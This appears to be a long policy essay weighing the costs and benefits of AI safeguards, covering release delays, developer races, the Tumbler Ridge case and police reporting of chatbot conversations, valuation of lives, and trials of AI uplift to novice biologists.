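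*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the harm from approving drugs that do not work and from rejecting drugs that do, for trials submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. A stricter standard reduces that chance but rejects more drugs that do work, unless the trial includes more patients. The paper uses data on the burden of each disease to find the standard that would minimise the expected harm from both errors.

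For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had few treatments, the best standard allowed a chance of roughly 24% to 28% of approving an ineffective drug. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best standard allowed a chance of 1.2% to 1.5%. The usual standard was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. Patients with little time left lose more by waiting and have less to lose from a drug that fails.

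AI models also differ in what people lose by waiting for them. A long delay would be hard to justify for a model that could help with an urgent medical problem and had little ability to do harm. Developers should wait much longer to release a slightly better chatbot that has a real chance of helping someone build a weapon. A fixed testing period for every model would be too long for some and too short for others, just as the 2.5% standard is too strict for some drugs and too lenient for others.

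The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug mainly endangers the patients who take it, while an AI model can also harm people who never chose to use it. Drug trials involve many similar patients, so statisticians can calculate how often a trial will give the wrong answer. AI developers have no comparable error rate for a model that behaves differently when someone gives it new tools.

A developer is also likely to be biased in the opposite direction from a drug regulator. During a delay, the company sees its lost sales every week, but it seldom learns which disaster the delay prevented. If developers are too hasty and regulators too cautious, each has some reason to listen to the other, and both should publish the numbers behind their decisions.

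### What if a rival doesn't wait?

A common objection is that if a careful developer delays, it only lets a less careful one get ahead. Roger Dearnaley makes a version of this argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Suppose a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. By its own estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

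That argument is much stronger against stopping for good than against a short delay. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when the company finishes first and 60% when a rival does, and the company has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance is 70%. Stopping for good would lower it to 60%. A six-week delay might lower the company's chance of finishing first from 50% to 45%, but the overall chance of a good outcome would still rise if the extra safety work raised the 80% figure to more than about 82%. These numbers are guesses, but they show that a company can become less likely to finish first and still make a good outcome more likely.

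A company may also overestimate how careful it is. If two developers each believe that they are the 80% company and their rival is the 60% company, at least one of them is wrong, but neither will stop.

When OpenAI announced its first pause in August 2026, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require one. Three months later, Anthropic announced its own delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Dearnaley thinks OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it about as much as the delay slowed Anthropic. If so, the two companies may have ended the year in much the same relative positions.

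A delay that a government imposes on every developer answers much of the objection, because no company gains a lead from another's caution. This makes the delay easier on each company, but it can cost the public more. When only one developer waits, its customers can often use a rival's model. If that model gives them 80% of the benefit they would have had from the delayed one, a delay that would otherwise cost users $200 million a week costs them $40 million. When every developer waits, users lose the full $200 million a week.

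An industry-wide delay can also protect the public better than a delay by one developer. If one developer holds back a dangerous ability but a rival releases a model that has it, the delay may prevent little harm. The harm is less likely if both wait. A government deciding whether to require one more week of delay should therefore weigh all the harm that an industry-wide delay would avert against all the benefits that users would receive later.

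The delay has to cover every developer close enough to overtake the ones that wait, and American law cannot easily bind Chinese companies. On Amodei's estimate of the gap between the two countries, one six-week delay would leave American developers well ahead. Four delays in a year would add up to 24 weeks, nearly all of a six-month lead. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he supports slowing down enough to develop it safely.

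Companies also need to know that their rivals are really waiting. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining a generation of models and be using the time for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each company deciding separately to slow down. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to introduce serious preventive controls.

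A government can encourage developers to finish safety work early by ending a delay once a developer meets a stated safety condition. With a fixed period, such as the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying before it uses some new models in its research, a developer gains nothing by finishing early. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes such a condition, requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer could then shorten its delay by producing the evidence sooner, but it would also have a reason to present weak evidence as strong.

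## When should a company read, keep or report private conversations?

Lost privacy is harder for a developer to price than computing, wrongful refusals or delay, which can at least be roughly estimated. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and sometimes their violent thoughts, and very few of those who describe violence go on to commit it. To find those few, a company has to screen everyone else's conversations too, store some of them and occasionally pass some to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to report a user who went on to kill eight people eight months later.

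### The Tumbler Ridge case

The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers. According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, the conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that OpenAI reported users only when it found "credible and imminent planning", and that it had found none in this case.

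OpenAI's staff had not all agreed about whether to alert the Canadian police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says employees discussed doing so before the company decided against it. British Columbia has since made a more serious allegation in a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, says the province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province's source is whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal.

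On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and then herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had been using a second account, which its system for catching returning banned users had not detected.

In the letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June. O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" earlier, so it seems to have begun before the shooting. She does not say whether OpenAI then reviewed accounts it had already closed. Those are the obvious accounts to review first when a company decides that its threshold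 was too high, provided it has kept the records.

Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police would have received some disturbing messages roughly eight months in advance. They might have found guns in the home and a teenager who needed help, or they might have made one visit and closed the file.

The lawsuits will test what OpenAI owed to people who were not its customers. Victims' families filed seven, and school staff and students filed 30 more in September, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported on 18 September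 that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the victims' and families' claims. The province sued three days later, seeking money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

### Why rare threats are hard to find

The need to report the account seems much more obvious in hindsight than it would have been at the time, among all the other accounts that mention violence.

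Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack and discuss it with the chatbot. An automated screen that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about a million other people. A second review of the flagged users then correctly flags 90% of those attackers again and clears 99.9% of the other people.

| | Attackers | Other people | Chance that a person in this group is an attacker |
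|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the screen | 90 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Kept by the second review | 81 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 13 |

Both checks are very accurate by ordinary standards, yet 12 of every 13 people who remain after both are harmless. If human reviewers do the second check and spend ten minutes on each case, a million cases will take 83 reviewers a full year. They will also read the private conversations of about 12,000 harmless people for every attacker they find.

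The assumption about the second review is probably the more optimistic of the two. If the screen mistakes a novelist's murder scene for a real plan, a tired reviewer may too. If the review clears 99% of harmless people instead of 99.9%, about 10,000 of them remain flagged, and the chance that a flagged person is an attacker falls to 1 in 124. The result also depends on how common attackers are. With 1,000 attackers instead of 100, the original system would report 810 of them along with the same 1,000 harmless people, so nearly half of its reports would be right. No screen of conversations will find an attacker who never mentions the plan to a chatbot.

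In Tumbler Ridge, the automated screen worked and the account reached human reviewers. The disagreement since then has been about how much evidence reviewers should need before calling the police. With a lower threshold, the company would find more attackers, but it would report more harmless people for each additional attacker than the average suggests. Suppose that under a lower threshold it reports 95% of the attackers and 0.5% of the others. It would then report about 85 attackers and 5,000 harmless people. That is four or five more attackers than before and 4,000 more harmless people, or nearly 900 for each additional attacker.

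### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. We therefore can't tell how many of the referrals involved real plots, which could be five or 150. At this rate OpenAI would make over 800 referrals a year, close to the 1,081 in the example, but the example's numbers are invented, so the similarity is not evidence of accuracy.

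According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse cases in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, some 300 times as many as its referrals over violence. US law requires companies to report apparent abuse material that they find. An illegal image is already evidence of a crime, but a reviewer who reads a violent message has to predict what its writer will do. A reporting duty that works reasonably well for images could therefore work badly for threats.

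The police seldom start these cases. Governments made 28 emergency requests for OpenAI's data in the first half of the year, far fewer than the referrals OpenAI made in the following quarter. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows it to disclose user data only through valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The second condition depends heavily on the company's judgement.

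OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. This is apparently the case in Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, in which a 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had recorded places she often went. OpenAI reported him, and he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, concludes that the report plausibly prevented harm. That seems right, given how specific the threat was.

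The other story is less clear. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. The police believe he was planning to kill his eight-year-old son, attack others and then kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Local police arrested him on 19 June because they thought he meant to act before the 20th. At his property they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. The officer in charge said the search corroborated everything the platform had provided.

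His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody before the authorities released him because the investigation had taken too long. Prosecutors have not charged him, but he has to wear an electronic monitor and stay away from his son. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once a person begins to carry it out, and investigators were still examining his phone for evidence that he had done so.

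### What each mistake costs a person

If a company misses an attacker, several people can die. The harm from a mistaken report varies much more, and the Brazilian case shows why it is so difficult to measure. The police searched the man's home and held him for 54 days, and they still could not say whether he would have hurt anyone. The report may have saved a child, or the man may have lost those days of freedom over some ugly messages. No attack took place either way, so even an honest company would struggle to count its own false alarms.

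A mistaken report can also frighten a child. Gülen (2025) reported that sheriff's officers in Florida arrested a 13-year-old who had asked ChatGPT, on a school device, about harming a classmate. The school's monitoring software flagged the question, not OpenAI, but a report from OpenAI could have led to the same arrest. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people, including those with mental health problems, tell chatbots.

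Reporting conversations to the police may do the most harm to some people who are never reported. A man troubled by violent thoughts may stop describing them to a chatbot if he expects it to lead to a police visit, and the chatbot then can't direct him to a doctor. OpenAI has treated suicide differently, citing privacy, a related concern. In September 2025, it sent suicidal users to crisis hotlines but did not report them to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

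How the police respond to a report matters as much as the company's threshold for making one. In the example, the company reports about 1,000 harmless people and 81 attackers. If the police stop half of those attackers, about 25 harmless people are reported for each attack prevented. Most people would probably accept 25 short, polite visits to prevent a school shooting. If each of the 25 spent 54 days in custody, they would together lose 3.7 years of freedom, and the reports would be much harder to defend. Governments could make early reports more acceptable by sending a trained crisis worker first when the evidence is weak.

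Companies can also respond to weak evidence without contacting the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports OpenAI's October announcement that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this continues. Since July, OpenAI has also told parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account for breaking its rules on violence. These measures make sense even when only one flagged person in thousands is dangerous, because a mistake does the user relatively little harm. They also protect less, because users can get around them. Van Rootselaar lost her account and regained access another way, and someone whose chat is ended can open a different company's chatbot, where nobody knows about the earlier warning.

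### Should the law require a report?

After the shooting, Solomon summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa. He said afterwards that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened to legislate if the company did not change quickly, and Eby called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. OpenAI responded in O'Leary's letter, promising a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. At the end of May, Giansante wrote that there was still no clear legal framework requiring AI companies to report dangerous behaviour.

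Banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorism, and health professionals must report some patients who pose a serious threat. An AI company sets its own threshold for reporting and faces no penalty for setting it badly. Giansante, expressing a personal view on the website of CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, calls this an accountability gap. Giansante expects that, without enforceable duties, incentives inside companies will continue to favour doing nothing.

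The comparison is useful, but banks and doctors have advantages that a chatbot company lacks. A doctor has usually met the patient and can ask follow-up questions. A Canadian bank sends its reports to a specialised financial intelligence agency, which analyses them before passing anything to the police. If Parliament wanted to copy the banking rules, it would need a similar body to receive reports from AI companies. Otherwise local officers, most of them untrained in telling a plan from a fantasy, would have to interpret thousands of conversations.

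Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a broad duty to report. He argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that low thresholds would expose users to police investigations "or worse" and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He also sees no reason why the duty would stop at chatbots, since companies carry or store most of what people now write, including emails, text messages and documents.

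Geist would first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and an annual count of the people they report. If those standards proved inadequate, the government could develop uniform ones. He thinks reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight, but he would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. The families could fairly reply that a company can follow a bad process perfectly. OpenAI seems to partly agree, since it has changed its criteria.

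His comparison with email is also questionable. A friend who receives a threat by email can call the police, but a threat typed into a chatbot has no human recipient, so the company may be the only one able to alert them. But the lack of a recipient also makes the conversation more like a diary, and few people would want the maker of a notebook to read what they wrote in it. Which comparison fits better may depend on what the chatbot does, because a company has more responsibility when its product helps to plan an attack than when a user merely confides in it.

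A duty to report that punishes missed reports but not unnecessary ones would also make it safest for companies to report almost everything they are unsure about. In the example, a company that skipped the second review would report a million harmless people, and the police would probably find fewer attackers than before because they could not investigate so many cases. A workable duty would need to penalise careless reporting as well, or protect companies that apply a reasonable standard in good faith.

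A reporting duty that applies only to what a company knows rewards companies for knowing less. British Columbia's case depends heavily on OpenAI having flagged the account, and a company that never looked would have had nothing to report or to explain afterwards. Parliament could close that loophole by requiring a minimum level of screening, but then the state would be ordering private companies to search everybody's conversations. Sharon Polsky, who heads the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned in BetaKit how far companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

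### Customers who pay for silence

Companies also have commercial reasons both to monitor conversations and to leave them private. A company named in every report of a school shooting loses trust and faces lawsuits, which gives it a reason to watch more closely. But it can also lose trust by reading its users' conversations. The practice was newsworthy in 2025, when heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reported that OpenAI sent worrying chats to human reviewers and might involve the police.

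Businesses are especially wary, and some pay the developer to keep no record of their prompts and answers. But without a record, the developer can't detect misuse spread over many conversations. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule for this reason, then let customers hold the records themselves when they objected.

A developer that insists on keeping records can lose business to one that doesn't. Competition creates the same problem for other costly safeguards. A common rule on retention would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered, but it would not cover someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, where no developer can see the conversation. The people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to switch, so very intrusive monitoring could mainly capture the conversations of innocent people.

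### Designs that reduce the conflict

Automated screening before any human reads a conversation is the easiest of these designs to defend. In the example, it keeps human reviewers from reading anything written by 99.9% of users. But the screen misses ten attackers, whose conversations no reviewer will see unless someone complains or the police ask. Some people would still object to a program examining every private message, but the objection is weaker when the program neither stores nor reports the messages it doesn't flag.

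A short retention period limits what a thief, a curious employee or a government can later obtain. But a strict 30-day limit would have erased the first half of the Brazilian farmer's messages before the last ones arrived. It would also have prevented OpenAI from reviewing the Tumbler Ridge account again months later with better criteria. A company can avoid much of this loss by deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping flagged ones longer. However, it would still miss plans that look suspicious only when someone reads several conversations together, and it would store the conversations of innocent people flagged by mistake for the longest time.

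Deletion can also hurt the person under suspicion. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer complained that investigators had received his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could show whether a user was pressing for practical help or following along in a dark conversation that the chatbot kept going. When a company reports a user, it should preserve the whole conversation and let the defence see it.

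A company could also hide the user's identity from reviewers at first. An AI model would summarise the flagged exchange without names, a reviewer would assess the summary, and only a second employee could unlock the account's details. This would protect users from gossip and prejudice, but the reviewer would lose useful context. A threat against "my school" is more worrying from a teenager the company has already banned than from a retired teacher writing a thriller. A summary can also miss a joke or make a vague wish sound like a plan. The reviewer would therefore need to read the original conversation before anyone called the police, and its details may reveal who the user is.

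Under Anthropic's arrangement for business customers, only the customer sees the alerts. This works well against a hijacked account or a reckless employee, but offers little protection if the customer is planning the harm, because nobody else receives the warning.

A company can publish its threshold with limited risk by explaining what kind of evidence leads to a report without revealing the phrases its software looks for. A user who knows the rule can still try to stay just below it, and the Brazilian investigators say that their suspect was already rewording questions to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI for saying so little in April about how it assesses cases. OpenAI has promised a safety report with "relevant data" every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular figures, such as referrals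 by country or the number of banned accounts. The most useful figures would be how many cases reviewers considered, how many they referred, and how many of those the police judged credible.

Outside review would give someone other than the company a say in the decision. Giansante describes talks between Solomon and Altman about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. These experts would have no sales to protect and could apply one standard to every company. But review would expose private conversations to more strangers, and it would take time. In the Brazilian case, the federal cybercrime unit sent the file to the state police three days before the arrest, which came a day before the supposed deadline. If the threat was real, a review that added two days would have delayed the arrest until it was too late.

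A company should therefore report urgent threats at once and let outsiders examine the decision afterwards. Outsiders should review a report in advance only when a few days' delay would make little difference. They would also need to see a sample of the cases the company chose not to report. If they had checked only OpenAI's referrals in the summer of 2025, they would have missed Van Rootselaar's account.

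## How can a policymaker compare the cost of a safeguard with the protection it gives?

A regulator deciding whether to require a safeguard has to weigh costs such as computing bills and lost privacy against benefits such as prevented attacks, even though they are measured in different units. Governments already make similar comparisons for roads, factories and power stations. US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

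### A comparison in five steps

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would make developers monitor all use of their most capable models. In this invented example, the developers spend $5 billion a year on computing to run these models, and monitoring would add 20%, or $1 billion a year.

The regulator should first estimate what developers would do without the rule. If companies responsible for $4 billion of the computing already monitor it and would continue, the rule costs only $200 million and adds protection only at the other companies. That protection may still be more than a fifth of the total, because attackers have a reason to choose a company that doesn't monitor.

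The regulator then estimates how much harm the rule would prevent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides this task into smaller estimates: how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much damage they do. Experts first estimate the harm from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then how much AI would add. A computer simulation combines their guesses into a range. Suppose attackers would cause $2 billion of expected harm a year without AI and $5 billion with it. AI adds $3 billion, so a safeguard that removes a third of AI's contribution would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year.

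Some companies define AI's contribution more narrowly. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could bring about with existing tools at the same scale or cost. That would exclude a model that doubled a familiar attack's chance of success, even though more people would be harmed.

The third step is to add up every cost, including benefits that users lose. If wrongful refusals cost users $300 million a year, delays cost them $100 million and review staff cost another $100 million, the total rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The regulator should leave out sales that merely move from one developer to another and subtract any savings, such as $50 million if monitoring also prevents that much account theft.

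Even when the benefits exceed the costs, the regulator should ask who benefits and who bears the costs. A rule could protect the public at large while a few thousand biologists receive most of the refusals. The regulator might keep the rule but require developers to let verified researchers bypass the filter.

Finally, the regulator varies the uncertain numbers to see whether the answer changes. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a safeguard appears to cost twice as much as it is worth, but the benefit could easily be three times the estimate, the regulator has not shown that the safeguard costs more than it is worth.

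### The break-even probability

The hardest number to find is usually the change in the chance of a disaster. A regulator can postpone that problem by calculating how large the change would have to be:

break-even probability = yearly cost of the safeguard ÷ loss if the disaster happens

If the disaster would cause $1 trillion of harm, monitoring that costs $1 billion a year pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000. A safeguard with an overhead of 1% costs $50 million and needs to cut the chance by only 0.005 points, or one in 20,000. Counting computing alone, the break-even values for other losses are:

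| Loss from the disaster | 20% overhead ($1 billion a year) | 1% overhead ($50 million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 percentage point | 0.05 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 points | 0.005 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.01 points | 0.0005 points |

If refusals, delay and staff bring the cost of monitoring to $1.5 billion, the middle figure rises from 0.1 to 0.15 points.

These figures are reductions in the chance of disaster, so whether a safeguard can achieve them depends on how likely the disaster already was. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes a fifth of the risk, which a good safeguard might do. Even a perfect safeguard could not achieve that cut if the yearly chance were only 0.05%.

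The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal cost-benefit analysis, recommends reporting break-even values as one aid to a decision. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would go further and let them settle most cases in which agencies can't quantify every cost and benefit. A break-even value can settle a case when every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of it. If some experts think monitoring cuts the chance of disaster by 0.02 points and others think 0.5, a break-even value of 0.1 leaves the decision open, but the experts can focus on whether the reduction is larger than 0.1.

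### How governments put a value on lives saved

Deaths might make up much of a trillion-dollar loss. Governments value them by what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is not the price of a particular person's life or fair compensation to that person's family.

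The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets out the method, and the department raises the figure as prices and real incomes grow. At $14.2 million a life, $1 trillion corresponds to about 70,000 deaths.

Governments also put a monetary value on injuries. HSE's checklist gives values in 2003 prices of about £1.34 million for a death, twice that for a death from cancer, £207,200 for a permanently disabling injury and £300 for cuts and bruises. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends using such values more consistently. If one agency spends $50 million for each life it saves while another turns down projects that would save a life for $5 million, moving money from the first to the second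 would save more people.

Future harm counts for less than present harm, and how much less depends on who does the analysis. HSE discounts costs at 3.5% a year but future health and safety benefits at an effective 1.5%, because people value safety more as they grow richer. At 1.5%, a $10 billion loss ten years away counts as $8.6 billion today, more than twice as much as it would for a company that discounts at 10%.

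An official can also leave lives out of the calculation. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported in January that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by cutting two air pollutants, because it considered its earlier estimates too uncertain. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method for valuing health risks, objected in Carrier Management (2026) that this gives expected lives saved a value of zero. He is right that leaving out an uncertain benefit biases the analysis against regulation. A regulator who treated AI catastrophes this way would conclude that no safeguard against them was worth even $50 million.

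### What Jones's model concludes, and a problem with it

Some people fear a loss far greater than $1 trillion. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers how much it would be worth paying to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US GDP per head (about $85,000).

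In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that time AI either causes extinction or the danger passes. If x is spending on safety, the chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·exp(−αx)

where δ₀ is the chance with no spending, φ is the share of that chance that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. It is best to keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Jones's central assumptions are that δ₀ is 1%, that money can remove half of it, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. He gives no weight to future generations.

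With these values, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with other values, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Spending nothing is best when the danger is small or money does little to reduce it.

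These budgets seem too large given the model's assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person if each life is valued at $10 million. The equations in the March 2025 version appear to include the protection from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of costs included, the first dollar spent would buy only about 40 cents' worth of protection at the central values, so the best budget would be zero.

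Spending is still worthwhile under the corrected arithmetic if the initial risk exceeds roughly 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected model supports spending about 8% of GDP. Jones's curve also leaves out any especially cheap fixes. If the first few billion dollars reduce the risk much more than later billions would, they could be worth spending even when the risk is well below 2.4%.

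Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the danger from AI completely, even on experts' lowest estimates of that danger. No known safeguard can do that, so their figure is better read as the value of complete safety than as a budget for existing safeguards.

### How much does AI help a novice in a laboratory?

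A regulator considering one safeguard needs a narrower estimate, such as how much an AI model would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Researchers can test part of this directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 participants in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques.

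The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours each weekday in a laboratory, working through five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no protocols, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so those filters could not explain a poor result.

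The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have helped with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After the trial, they combined the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, and the low end would mean that AI made success less likely.

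The trial found no significant difference between people with and without AI, but so few finished the core tasks that it could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is even weaker evidence about later models. The participants mostly used models released by June 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Newer models make fewer of the errors that held participants back, such as wrong DNA sequences. People are also getting better at using AI, and 40% of the AI group in this trial never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. But the trial was easier than a real attack in other ways, because participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to combine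 the steps into one project.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Both findings can be true, because a model may supply knowledge that a beginner does not yet have the manual skill to apply. In that case, the danger would grow if machines took over more of the physical work.

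To use such findings, a regulator must still estimate how laboratory skill affects the chance of an attack, which for now depends on expert judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At $14.2 million a life, 100,000 deaths would be a loss of $1.42 trillion, so the increase of 1.2 percentage points adds about $17 billion a year in expected harm. Monitoring that costs $1 billion would pay for itself if it prevented about 6% of that harm.

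If the experts are far too pessimistic and AI adds only 0.03 points, the expected harm is $426 million a year, and monitoring that costs $1 billion would not be worth buying even if it worked perfectly. A classifier that costs $50 million would still pay for itself by removing 12% of the harm. Making a safeguard cheaper therefore also makes the decision depend less on the uncertain estimate of how much risk AI adds.

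### Three ways to decide

Suppose a regulator has its best estimates of the costs and benefits of three safeguards against a $1 trillion loss. It could require a safeguard only when the benefit at least equals the cost. It could follow British safety law, which requires a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Or it could take a precautionary approach, requiring strong safeguards for any model that crosses a capability threshold, without comparing costs and benefits each time.

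| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Cut in yearly chance | Expected harm prevented | Equal weighing | British test (factor of 10) | Precaution, model over threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient classifier | $50 million | 0.02 points | $200 million | Require | Require | Require |
| Broad monitoring | $1 billion | 0.04 points | $400 million | Reject | Require | Require |
| Weaker monitoring | $1 billion | 0.005 points | $50 million | Reject | Reject | Require |

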